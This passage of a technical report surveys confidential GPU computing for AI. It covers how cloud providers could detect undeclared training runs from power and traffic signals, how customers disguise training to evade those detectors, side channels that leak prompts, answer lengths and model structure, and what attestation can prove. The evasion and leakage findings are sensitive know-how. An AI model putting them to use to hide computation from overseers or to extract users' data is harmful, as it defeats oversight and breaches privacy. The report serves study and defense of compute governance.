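|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 43–100% | Nine readings, disguise new to the detector |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | At least 99% for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth | Current probe, disguise new to the detector |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% | Current probe, complete and honest reference |
| Kimpson and colleagues | 87% after a day for the best disguise | Simulated facility meter |

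Gargiulo and Kulp raised their lowest result to at least 98% by adding a rule that checks for the short dip in current during an optimizer update. They set the rule to cause no false alarms on their existing recordings, but it caused some on recordings they had held back.

This trade-off can be much worse on someone else's machine. Kimpson fitted two forests to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and tested them on his own recordings. The forest fitted without disguised training missed one of his hidden runs and wrongly flagged 2.4% of prefill. The forest fitted with disguised training detected that run, but it flagged every window of prefill as training. Both classified decode correctly. A provider that installed the second forest would repeatedly flag any customer that runs prefill on separate servers, and it could not have predicted this from the published accuracy figures.

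Disguising training makes it less efficient, which helps the provider. The four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the best disguise hid up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but the detector still caught 87% of the runs by combining weak evidence over a day. When the researchers trained a very small model with this disguise, it needed 93% more computation to match one trained without it. That could be prohibitive for a customer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a run, though perhaps not for a government that wants the result badly enough.

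### Nobody has tested this in confidential mode

None of these studies reports a test on a GPU in confidential mode. The main reason to think their results would carry over is Asad and Grunseid's finding that well-configured confidential inference uses almost the same energy per token as ordinary inference. Encrypting the traffic on the links also doesn't remove the backward pass or the optimizer update, so training would probably still show up in power measurements.

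But that finding is about averages, and the detectors rely on patterns in time, which confidential mode does change. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs lengthens the low-power part of a training step, so the dips in power should last longer, which might even make training easier to recognize.

Confidential computing may change inference more than training. With an unmodified inference program and 64 simultaneous requests, Asad and Grunseid found that the average time between a user's tokens rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds, because the GPU had to wait for the encrypted copy after every step. That slows decoding from about 182 steps a second to about 121. Both rates are below 200 hertz, the range where Gargiulo and Kulp found the clearest differences between kinds of work. The pauses might cause a detector fitted on ordinary machines to misclassify the work, though patched software would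 bring the decoding rate almost back to normal. It is unknown whether any effect on accuracy would be positive or negative, or how large it would be.

A provider could answer much of this question without any customer's cooperation. It owns the GPUs and the meters, so it can run known training and inference jobs on one of its own confidential machines, using several kinds of software, and fit a detector to the results. A few days on one eight-GPU server would produce more data than any of the studies that used a current probe.

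Detection is harder to test at scale. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one server and trained models of up to 70 billion parameters. They detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, which they credit partly to the traffic between GPUs. None of their nine readings measures that traffic, so their classifier must have picked up its effects on power and utilization. The two studies with a current probe used a single GPU. The only evidence here for runs on thousands of GPUs is the simulation.

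None of the three sets of recordings lists reinforcement learning among its workloads, though it may look like a chatbot service for most of the day even when nobody tries to disguise it. Rahman and Tajdari also say they did not test services with many simultaneous users. These are probably the most common inference jobs in a commercial cloud, and their false-positive rate matters more to a provider than the rate for video rendering.

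Large runs also show up in the provider's records of traffic between servers, which none of the detectors described here uses. Outsiders don't have this evidence, because the traffic stays on the data center's internal network, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out.

The provider can also limit this traffic. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links between them. The slow links would keep the groups from joining in one large training run, so the provider wouldn't need to work out what each group was doing. The limit would work equally well on encrypted traffic. Scher and Thiergart think it would be harder to get around than a detector that relies on power. But it could also hamper legitimate services that move a lot of data, such as video processing, and new training methods that need less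 communication would weaken it.

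## What private information do the same signals give away, and can they be hidden?

The signals that help a provider tell training from inference can also reveal what customers want to keep private. Researchers have used packet sizes, timing and electromagnetic emissions to learn what a user asked about, how long the answer was and how a model is built. Most assumed an observer other than the provider, and none reported a test on a GPU in confidential mode.

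### What a chatbot's packets reveal

A chatbot service usually sends its answer in small pieces as the model produces them. Encryption hides the text but barely changes the length of each piece. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone watching the encrypted connection could recognize a sensitive topic. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timing. They projected that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, the classifiers for 17 of the models would find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. This projection goes far beyond the test data, and the researchers advise reading it conservatively.

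In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten fairly small open models. From packet sizes and timing alone, they identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. They also identified which of six types a request was, such as writing code or summarizing a text, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with 17% for random guessing. They could often tell which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was working on. In all these tests, the observer already had labeled traffic from every candidate, which makes the problem easier than it would be in practice.

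These studies assume an observer such as an internet provider. A cloud provider can observe the packets just as well, because they cross its switches and confidential mode does not change their size.

### What a neighbor on the same server can learn

Another customer on the same server may also be able to learn something about a workload. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave an observer one GPU in a server while a language model ran on another. The observer had no special privileges and could not access performance counters or the other workload's data. It could only time its own GPU's reads from its own part of the server's main memory. Those reads slowed down when the other GPU was writing heavily to memory behind the same controller.

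The duration of each slowdown indicated the length of the model's answer. The rank correlation between estimated and actual lengths (1 means a perfect ordering) was 0.99 when the researchers set the answer lengths, but fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model could also stop on its own. The observer also had to tell where one request ended and the next began, and succeeded in six of nine fresh runs on the larger models. The observer could not separate requests that came within a second of each other.

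The observer could sometimes tell whether the model had refused a request, because some models' refusals are much shorter than their answers. Balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for guessing, reached 0.955 on a model with half a billion parameters. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it was 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs, and a third run produced no usable result. The observer could not tell refusals from answers on a Mistral model because it rarely refused.

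All of these models kept part of their data in main memory and wrote to it steadily. The observer did no better than chance in four configurations of a production setup, which ran vLLM and moved its KV cache to main memory in short bursts. In a separate test with artificial traffic, no leak appeared below an average of about 2 GB/s, though the researchers consider this threshold only indicative.

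Song and colleagues mention confidential computing only as related work and don't say they turned it on. Their results suggest that it might weaken this leak, because they saw no signal from transfers that went through a bounce buffer or kept reusing a small region of memory. Confidential mode sends bulk data through staging buffers, and the 517 KB messages that Asad and Grunseid observed suggest that these buffers are small. But NVIDIA's staging buffers may behave differently from the ones in the experiment.

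Some providers also divide a single GPU among several customers, using an NVIDIA feature that gives each customer a separate share of the cores, cache and memory. Gu, Levine and colleagues found in *Behind Bars* that a customer in one partition of an H100 could still identify the language model running in another and estimate how many tokens went in and came out. NVIDIA lists this partitioning together with confidential mode as an official configuration, but the researchers could not test it because NVIDIA had not yet released the driver.

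### How close observers can get to the text and the model

A provider has more control over the machine than a neighbor does. As of May 2026, *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, found no systematic study of how language models leak information inside protected environments. A few months later, in *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) recovered prompts and answers from a confidential virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. The recovered text scored above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

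The observer in that study was the host, which makes the result the most worrying one for customers. However, the model ran on the main processor instead of a GPU, and its software skipped the parts of the model that a given token didn't need, so its pattern of memory use depended on the text. The observer also had a copy of the base model's weights. A host can't watch individual accesses to memory inside the GPU this way, so the result doesn't carry over directly to confidential GPUs.

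Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) used a decoder to reconstruct text from the choice of experts alone. The model they studied, gpt-oss-20b, picks 4 of 32 experts for each token in each of its 24 layers. Given all the choices for a 32-token passage, the decoder recovered 91.2% of the tokens.

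The researchers started from a complete record of the choices and did not measure any side channel. They suggest that an observer might get such a record by watching which GPU is active when the experts are spread over several GPUs. In a busy service, each GPU works on tokens from many users at once, which would presumably make one user's choices much harder to separate.

GPUs also give off electromagnetic signals. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (February 2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues used an antenna to work out the structure of a neural network from up to six meters away. They identified the layers with 97.6% accuracy and settings such as layer size with 94.0%. Their method also worked through walls, but they tested five consumer GPUs one at a time and left language models spread over several GPUs to future work. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues placed a sensor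 close to the chip and extracted weights from the specialized matrix units that do most AI work. Providers can put a sensor wherever they like in their own buildings, but they would have to pick out one GPU among hundreds or thousands.

### What the defenses cost

Some defenses would also remove signals that a provider could use to classify workloads:

| Defense | Cost | What workload classification would lose |
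|---|---|---|
| Encrypting command-queue headers | No published figure, probably small | Command types, which none of the detectors use |
| Constant-time handling of the driver's small transfers | No published figure, probably small | Nothing |
| Padding small GPU copies to 64 KB | About 3 microseconds per copy | The number of simultaneous requests |
| Sending users decoy packets | Two to three times the traffic | Accurate counts of outgoing data |
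| Padding a job's main-memory use to 256 MiB | Extra memory traffic, not fully measured | Possibly some accuracy in staging-buffer volumes |
| Separate memory controllers for each customer | Fewer customers per server | Nothing |
| Disabling performance counters | Customers can't profile their software | Direct counts of operations |
| Running dummy work on the GPU | Slower service | The power pattern and an accurate average |

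The operator can still see allocation and rental time under every defense in the table. It can also still see average power under every defense except dummy work, though the extra traffic changes it slightly.

Gu and colleagues, who traced the link between processor and GPU, recommend the first two defenses, with random noise as an alternative to constant timing. They give no figures for the slowdown, but the driver makes so few small transfers that slowing them all to the speed of the slowest would be hard to notice. Encrypting the headers would hide what kind of command the driver sent, but the host might still see that it had sent one.

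Each decode step ends with a short copy of the new tokens. Padding that copy to 64 KB would hide the number of simultaneous requests, up to 16,384, though the provider could still count the steps. In Asad and Grunseid's measurements, a 64 KB copy takes 3 microseconds longer than a 4 KB copy, so padding would add less than 0.03% to a 13-millisecond step.

Large transfers are much more expensive to disguise. An inference service would have to write more than 23 TB of useless data to storage each day to imitate the hourly checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter training job. Few customers would pay for that, so large checkpoints will probably remain a usable sign of training.

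Padding a chatbot's replies adds less overhead but is less effective. OpenAI, Microsoft and Cloudflare have added random-length data to streamed replies. McDonald and Bar Or tested this on one model, and their classifier's score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Grouping tokens in fives and sending decoy packets also lowered the score on a similar model by only a few points. They think random padding is probably enough against current methods, but the score was still high, and better classifiers could make the leak exploitable again.

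Some services reuse stored results for text they have already processed, so a faster reply can reveal that someone else has sent the same text. *Mirage* (2026) describes a system that delays replies only when it detects someone probing for this leak, so ordinary requests have only a small fixed overhead. This approach wouldn't work against a provider that only reads meters and packet sizes, because such a provider sends no probes to detect.

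Both defenses against the shared-memory leak worked well in tests. When the target padded its memory use to 256 MiB, the balanced accuracy of an observer that had adapted to the defense fell from 0.96 to chance. Separate memory controllers reduced the neighbor's effect on the observer's read times from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3 nanoseconds. The server in that test had two processors, each with its own memory, so a similar server with eight GPUs could keep only two customers apart this way. A provider that rents out GPUs one at a time would have to change how it sells them.

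### Why disabled counters are the hardest case

Performance counters, the most direct measure of computation, can also expose content. Nuriyev and Kulp reconstructed text from a model's choice of experts, and they cite earlier research that used NVIDIA's counters to infer that choice. NVIDIA therefore has a good reason to turn the counters off in confidential mode.

Turning off the counters doesn't stop the timing leaks, because the observers in the shared-memory study and in *Behind Bars* worked without them. On GPUs that predate confidential mode, *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) used counters for traffic between GPUs to identify which 3D character someone was rendering in a different virtual machine on Google's cloud. NVIDIA had issued a driver update that could restrict these counters, but a customer could get them back by installing an earlier driver.

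Xiao and colleagues suggest running other neural networks on the same GPU to hide its electromagnetic signals, but warn that this could slow the real work significantly. The dummy work would also disturb the power readings that training detectors use, reducing oversight even further. Shielding the machine is better for a provider that wants to keep those readings, because it blocks the electromagnetic signals without changing the electricity the server uses.

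### Close every leak, or keep some signals?

Gu and colleagues treat any remaining leak as a flaw, because exposed metadata and timing can reveal how a program behaves. One argument for this view is that a leak that looks harmless today may reveal more to someone with a better decoder. In Nuriyev and Kulp's tests, a simple decoder that worked on one token at a time recovered 63.1% of the text, while one that used the whole sequence recovered 91.2% from the same kind of record.

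Anyone with the right access can measure a signal, whatever they intend to do with it. A provider might install a power probe to look for undeclared training, and an employee or intruder could then use it to study a customer's model.

Heim and colleagues, by contrast, want regulators to rely on providers' metadata and see no conflict with confidentiality as long as nobody reads the customer's code or data. If customers could hide all of these signals, a provider would have to trust customers' descriptions of their work or ask for other evidence.

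The two positions conflict mainly over performance counters, detailed power readings and the volume of bulk traffic. The provider can close the leaks between neighboring customers without losing anything useful for oversight, because it has its own records and meters. Hiding the queue headers and the timing of the driver's small transfers wouldn't hurt oversight either.

### Can a provider keep only the coarse signals?

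Nobody appears to have tested a system that hides the fine signals and keeps the coarse ones, but published measurements give some idea of how well it would work. In simulation, two readings a second from a facility-wide power meter were enough to find most large training runs. That rate would be too slow to reconstruct text from expert choices, because a 24-layer model that takes 13 milliseconds per decode step spends about half a millisecond on each layer and runs through more than 900 layers between readings. It would also be too slow for the electromagnetic method, which sampled its signal eight million times a second.

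An ordinary power meter might still reveal an answer's length if a server handles one request at a time. The observer in the shared-memory study estimated length from how long the activity lasted, and longer answers take many seconds. Protection then has to come from combining many requests. When the neighbor in that study handled two requests at once, the observer could make out only two periods of activity across sixty requests. A meter covering a busy service with hundreds of users should reveal even less about any one of them.

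A provider could limit detailed monitoring to customers with enough GPUs for a large training run. Those customers usually serve many people at once, so the readings would expose little about individual users. Monitoring would reveal more about a hospital running a private model on one GPU, but that workload is too small to matter for this kind of oversight.

Filtering is a harder choice for power changes that occur between about one and 200 times a second, because they help detect training but can also include individual decode steps. Someone who can see these steps can count the tokens in an answer if the service has only one user at the time. Filtering out this range would protect such users, but the provider would lose the dips that the current-probe methods rely on. It could still use the slower rhythm of large training runs, though the evidence for this comes only from simulation.

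Even infrequent readings reveal commercial secrets. A provider can use a service's average power draw to estimate how many tokens it produces, and the amount of data it loads to estimate roughly how large its model is. Google and Microsoft rent out GPUs and also develop their own models, so some customers would be giving this information to a competitor. A contract can forbid the provider from using the information, but no available defense hides it without excessive overhead.

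Customers also cannot confirm that a provider reads its meters slowly. The provider owns the power supply and can attach a faster instrument without telling anyone. NVIDIA has more control over readings from inside the GPU, because it decides what the management controller can report in confidential mode. It could set and publish a maximum rate for each GPU's power readings, so customers would know how much detail their provider gets from those readings.

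## What does attestation prove today, and to whom?

A provider that relies on meters and traffic has to guess what a customer's machine is doing. Attestation reports, which customers use to check providers, are stronger evidence because the hardware signs them. But they describe the machine and the software it started with, and contain almost nothing about the job it is running.

### Checking one GPU

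NVIDIA burns a unique, permanent secret key into each GPU at the factory and issues a certificate for it, as Gu and colleagues describe for the H100. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with hashes of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign reports. Changing the firmware therefore changes the attestation key.

A program called the verifier, running inside the customer's confidential virtual machine, then checks the GPU in four steps:

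1. It collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and its factory key, and the driver supplies the other three, which lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier replaces the root with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
2. It checks the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
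3. It requests a report from the GPU. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of something such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and it identifies the driver and firmware versions. It also includes a random number that the verifier chose for this check, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's published reference values for those versions, checks the signature on them and compares them with the records. If any record doesn't match, the GPU fails.

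Customers can also send the report to NVIDIA's attestation service, which returns a signed list of results. In the current format, NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 items for each GPU, none of which describes the program the GPU runs. Most concern certificates and reference values. The others include the GPU's model and identity number, its software versions, and whether secure boot and debugging are on.

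A GPU that is working normally and hasn't been tampered with can still fail attestation. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA permanently turns off faulty memory channels so that the chip can stay in service. This repair changes the measurements, which can make the GPU fail attestation with certain older drivers.

A pass also doesn't prove that the NVIDIA driver is unmodified. The results mention "driver" measurements, but the check still passed when a developer loaded a modified driver. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* explains that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, not the driver itself. The driver sets up the keys for all traffic to the GPU, so a tampered driver could expose the customer's data. Only the processor's report can rule out such tampering.

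### Adding the processor's report

Intel and AMD processors produce their own signed reports on the confidential virtual machine. Each report identifies the processor's security version and includes a launch measurement, a hash of the virtual machine's initial memory contents. The report also has a 64-byte field that software inside the virtual machine can fill with anything, usually a random number from the verifier or the hash of an encryption key.

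On AMD, the launch measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, the small program that starts the operating system, according to *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a study of confidential computing in public clouds. An optional extension adds hashes of the operating system's kernel, startup files and boot settings. Intel's TDX has four additional registers, to which the firmware and later software can add hashes as they load. The customer has to set up this longer chain of measurements if it wants the processor's report to cover the GPU driver.

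A customer needs both reports. The processor's report can show that the virtual machine is protected even when the GPU attached to it is an ordinary one whose memory the host can read. The GPU's report shows that a confidential GPU exists, but the customer's data may go to a different GPU. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an Ars Technica article from October 2025, explains that NVIDIA's reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine, so an attacker can "borrow" a valid report from another GPU. The random number doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can pass it along to the other GPU.

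There are several ways to tie the GPU's attestation to the processor's. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts the GPU's result in the free field of the processor's report, presumably as a hash, since the field is small. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), testers at CENSUS, a security company in Athens, put the hash of a server's certificate in the processor's report and then attested the GPU over a connection that used the same certificate. Intel (2026) says that a GPU alone is not a complete protected environment. It offers a service that checks both reports and returns one signed result for up to eight GPUs.

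All of these methods depend on the software in the virtual machine to fetch the report from the GPU it is actually using. The customer therefore needs to know what that software is, and the processor's measurement has to include it.

### The same measurement for training and inference

| What someone might want to know | GPU report | Processor report |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the hardware is genuine | Covered | Covered |
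| Whether the firmware is a known version | Covered | Covered |
| Whether confidential mode is on | Covered | Covered |
| Whether the GPU driver is unmodified | Not covered | Covered if the customer extends the measurements |
| Which operating system and programs were present at launch | Not covered | Covered if the customer extends the measurements |
| What the machine has run since then, for how long and on what data | Not covered | Not covered, unless software inside records it |
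| Where the machine is | Not covered | Not covered |

Suppose a customer starts a machine from a standard image that contains Linux, NVIDIA's driver, Python and the AI library PyTorch. Assume the measurements cover every file in the image, which is better coverage than most customers get. Both attestation reports pass verification. The customer then connects over an encrypted channel and sends a short script.

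The script might train a model or serve one. The measurement is the same in both cases because the files in the image are the same and the script arrived later. PyTorch contains the code for both jobs, so its presence doesn't show which one the script does.

CENSUS also followed this order, and its testers uploaded the workload last, after both checks had passed. A customer with secret code has little choice but to do the same, because the boot image isn't secret. The host copies it into memory before the protection starts and can read it, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Anything private has to arrive afterward, over an encrypted connection or from an encrypted disk. The launch measurement therefore mostly covers software that the customer doesn't mind showing.

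A customer could put the training script in the image, which would change the measurement, but a hash alone doesn't reveal what a program does. A provider would have to examine the image to interpret the hash, and even then the same program might train or serve depending on a setting it reads later. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) makes a similar point about proprietary software. Someone without access to the program can confirm from a matching measurement only that something with that hash is running. *Attestable Audit* and *PAL*M* (2026) therefore propose attesting to properties of the workload itself.

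Attestation also doesn't show how long a job runs. Someone can request a new GPU report every hour, and each report that passes verification will show that the GPU is still genuine and correctly configured, but not whether or how the GPU was used between reports. Eisoldt and colleagues found that on Azure's AMD machines, a Microsoft software layer requested the processor's report at startup and stored it, so a customer who asked for a report later got the stored copy.

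Attestation also doesn't show where code is running. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes this gap and proposes combining the attestation report with evidence from a separate security chip in the server to show that the machine is in a known data center. A related problem affects products already in use, including a system that Meta uses for WhatsApp. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues tested seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection, and none stopped an attacker from redirecting the connection to a different machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

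### What audits of cloud services found

Attestation is supposed to let customers use a cloud without trusting the company that runs it. In early 2025, Eisoldt and colleagues examined five services from the three largest providers to find out whether it does, but none of the services ran on GPUs.

| Service | What the customer could check | What it had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Azure virtual machine, AMD | Operating system, if it trusted Microsoft's software layer | That layer and the firmware, both closed-source |
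| Azure containers, AMD | Container contents and launch rules, if it trusted the system enforcing them | That system, which was closed-source |
| Amazon virtual machine, AMD | Firmware, which was open-source | Operating system, which an Amazon tool modified before launch |
| Google virtual machine, AMD | Firmware hash, but only against Google's own value | Firmware and operating system |
| Google virtual machine, Intel | Operating system, if it trusted the firmware | Firmware, which was closed-source |

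No service let customers verify everything that could affect their data, so they had to trust the provider as well as the chipmaker. Amazon's open firmware was an advantage because customers could rebuild it and compare the hash, but the measurement did not cover the operating system. Google's Intel service measured more, but the measurements depended on firmware that nobody outside Google could inspect.

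Eisoldt and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Governments can require cloud providers to hand over data, and letting customers supply their own firmware is difficult. Some customers mainly want protection from business partners who share the same computation, and are happy to trust the cloud provider.

CENSUS tested a combination closer to what AI companies need, an Intel TDX virtual machine with an H100 on Google Cloud. Google was offering these machines in a private preview in April 2025. The basic checks on each chip worked, but Intel's service for checking both together did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS had to link the two reports itself. Intel's documentation from June 2026 lists the combined check for the H100 and B200 on some clouds.

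The testers also tried to reproduce the reference values instead of accepting them. They rebuilt Intel's TDX report-signing program from its source code and got the expected hash. They could not do this for the TDX module, the software that isolates the virtual machine, because Intel provided no way to reproduce it. Google supplied a tool for checking its firmware but not the source code, so a customer could confirm that the firmware was the version Google had approved, but not what it did.

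CENSUS also points out that Intel could sign a false report that would pass every check, because it can derive the private key that certifies each processor's signing key. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but the possibility means that attestation still requires trust, now in the manufacturer instead of the provider.

ANSSI considers confidential computing inadequate against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted attacks, and advises anyone worried about that to choose a provider they trust or use dedicated hardware. One reason is that cloud customers can't verify every step of a confidential virtual machine's startup. Checks usually stop at the kernel and don't cover the customer's own programs, which run above it. ANSSI wants providers to open their firmware and let customers measure everything from the firmware to the application.

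ANSSI still recommends turning on confidential virtual machines as an extra layer of protection. Eisoldt and colleagues say that these services are, strictly speaking, superfluous if the customer has to trust the provider anyway. ANSSI's position seems more reasonable, because memory encryption makes attacks by other tenants harder and forces a curious employee to mount an active attack instead of just reading memory.

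The hardware also has weaknesses. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues forged Intel attestation reports with a cheap device on the memory bus (*DDRop*, 2026). Intel (2025) maintains that such physical attacks are outside the protection it promises. Also in September, *Mior* (2026) described a way to forge AMD reports with software alone.

A provider that exploited any of these gaps could see far more than metadata. But it would be attacking its own customers, so the gaps are no basis for routine oversight.

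### Who checks whom

The relying party in attestation is whoever acts on the result. Today that is usually the customer, who normally acts by releasing a key, and the provider is the party under suspicion. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a template for documenting confidential computing deployments, requires someone to register the hash of the approved image before the production key can be released. If the provider swaps the image, the measurement no longer matches the registered hash. The altered machine may still start, but it shouldn't receive the key to the model's weights.

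A provider that read the same reports would learn very little from them. It bought the GPUs, so it already knows they are genuine. It also controls whether confidential mode is on. Because it copies the boot image into memory, it could calculate the launch measurement itself. The customer, meanwhile, decides which programs to load later and what to write in the free field of the processor's report.

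Reference values are also a problem. NVIDIA publishes them for its firmware, and a customer can calculate them for an image it built. But a provider has no list of hashes for "training programs" and "inference programs", and couldn't make one for private software it has never seen. The provider would also normally depend on the customer to pass on the reports, since the customer's virtual machine requests them.

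Attacks on the memory bus are a serious concern when the provider is the suspect, because the provider can open the server. The concern goes away when the roles are reversed and the customer is the suspect, because a customer renting the server remotely can't attach anything to its memory. It returns when a company trains models in its own data center and has to satisfy a regulator, because the company under suspicion then has physical access to the hardware.

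## Could attestation carry workload claims to the provider?

A workload claim is a short statement about a job, such as "this machine trained a model on eight GPUs from Monday to Tuesday". The free field in the processor's attestation report has room for the hash of such a claim, so a customer could send its provider a signed claim using hardware that data centers already have. The signature would prove which software wrote the claim, but not that the claim is true, so the provider would also need a reason to trust that software.

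*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims about the amount of computation, claims about the kind of work, and more detailed claims, such as that a dataset contains no weapons research. A provider that wants to know whether a customer is training a large model mainly needs the first two. Such a claim could come from a program that can do only one thing, a monitor that watches whatever the customer runs, or the GPU itself.

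### A program that can only serve a model

Suppose the customer runs an inference server whose source code is public and which cannot train models. The provider compiles the same source, calculates the expected launch measurement and compares it with the one in the processor's report. If the two match, and the measurement covers everything the machine can run, the provider knows the machine only does inference.

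*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes much of what such a server needs, though its purpose is to let a model's owner, its users and a cloud provider work together without trusting one another. The protected program is a loader that receives encrypted weights, obtains the key after attestation and answers prompts. The program isn't secret, and everyone involved should be able to read its source and confirm that the compiled version matches, ideally because the build process produces an identical file every time. The provider's own software launches the program and checks its attestation, so the provider would already receive the measurement.

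*Confidential Workload Governance* (2025), a set of rules from the industry group Confidential Computing Consortium, would also make such checks easier. It calls for as little code as possible inside the protected machine, recommends reproducible builds, and requires attestation to cover security-sensitive settings. But it doesn't propose telling providers what kind of work a machine does, and the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic doesn't cover training.

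A server with no optimizer in its source code might still be used for training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the loader to work with many models, so it receives the model's architecture as encrypted data along with the weights. If the loader accepted architectures as program code, a customer could send it training code. Even if it accepted only a fixed set of operations, someone could perhaps disguise a backward pass as an unusual model, because a backward pass also consists mostly of matrix multiplications. A safer server would accept only a few known architectures, never change the weights, and output only tokens. One update to a 70-billion-parameter model changes 140 GB of weights, which would take a very long time to send out a few bytes at a time.

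The claim could also identify the model. Imamura sketches an open-source server that hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to its attestation evidence. A provider could then confirm that a machine had served the same model all month. The provider would learn nothing else about the weights unless they were public, in which case it could identify them by calculating their hash itself.

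The hash would also help the provider detect reinforcement learning. A server that generates answers for a training run could truthfully claim to do only inference, but its hash would keep changing as it loaded updated weights, whereas a chatbot service might keep the same weights for weeks.

As of December 2026, most of the components exist, including confidential GPUs, attestation and tools for reproducible builds. Someone would still have to write a restricted server that is fast enough for commercial use, and reviewers would have to examine every new version. The closed firmware, which kept customers from fully checking cloud machines, is less of a problem here because the provider supplied it.

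### A monitor inside the customer's machine

A restricted server is no use to a team that changes its training code every day. For that team, the measured software could instead be a monitor that runs beside the job and signs a summary of it, while the code stays private.

The closest working system is *PAL*M*, which runs on an Intel TDX machine with one H100. Someone requests an operation, such as training a model or answering a prompt, and includes a random number. The measured software runs the operation and hashes its inputs and outputs. It then puts the operation's name, the random number and the hashes into the processor's report, with a GPU attestation token as part of the evidence. For a training run, this links the finished model to its architecture, dataset and training settings without revealing any of them.

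Large datasets complicate this because training software often reads records from disk in random order, and the host could alter a record after the software had checked it. *PAL*M* therefore hashes each record as it is read and combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on the order. This increased the time needed to calculate statistics for a large collection of books from 332 minutes to 577. Loading the whole dataset into memory and hashing it once added about four seconds. The developers report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations, but they trained only a 124-million-parameter model and fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters.

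*PAL*M* doesn't count operations, but measured software that knew the size of the model and the number of training tokens could estimate them. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, and twice as many in the backward pass, so

training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

The software could do this calculation privately and publish only a range. For a mixture-of-experts model, it would count only the weights that each token uses.

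*PAL*M* can attest to an operation because its own measured code carries it out. Monitoring arbitrary code is harder. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for detecting security breaches. The paper is a draft from two companies and MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization. Software inside the confidential machine checks the hardware, files and running programs, every 60 seconds by default. It keeps the detailed evidence inside the machine and sends out only a signed verdict. If the machine stops responding for two intervals, the system treats that as a failure.

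The draft also includes measures to stop customers from tampering with the monitor. The platform vendor sets the reference values for the operating system and monitoring software, and a customer can't override them. On AMD processors, the monitor can run at a more privileged level than the customer's operating system.

However, this monitor watches events such as program launches and network connections, which are weak evidence of whether a GPU is training a model. Spina and colleagues note that evidence of GPU behavior depends on vendors' telemetry, which has no common standard yet. They also warn that file hashing may miss Python code that a program loads or generates as it runs.

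NVIDIA's software presents another obstacle. If kernel launches happen in the closed CUDA part of the driver, as Gu and colleagues found, a monitor in the operating system could detect that the GPU was busy but not what it was computing. NVIDIA would have to give the monitor access to this information, or the monitor would have to make every program use one approved copy of the CUDA library.

MITRE (2026) released the draft on July 16 and invited comments until August 31, according to its *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* page. Under the draft, providers receive only evidence about hardware and firmware, not the monitor's findings about a customer's software, because hiding the workload from them is "the entire point of confidential computing". MITRE's *Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026), an annex to the draft, covers services that providers run to help others check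 confidential machines, not claims that customers send to providers. The same mechanisms could carry a workload claim, but someone would have to define the claim, and customers would have to agree to send it.

### Repeating part of the work

A provider would have more reason to believe a monitor's summary if it could check samples of the work. In 2023, Shavit proposed "training transcripts", which O'Gara and colleagues describe as snapshots of a model's weights saved during training. A verifier can repeat the training between two snapshots and see whether it gets the same result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests doing this in a data center that both sides trust not to leak the code or data.

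The check could also run inside a confidential machine. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that lets customers check a company that fine-tunes models for them. The company trains outside the protected environment, and protected software recomputes samples of the work on request. The developers chose this approach because they consider it impractical to train a large model within one server's protected environment. A provider could use the same idea to check its customers. It would pick parts of a transcript at random, and measured software would recompute them and report only whether the results matched.

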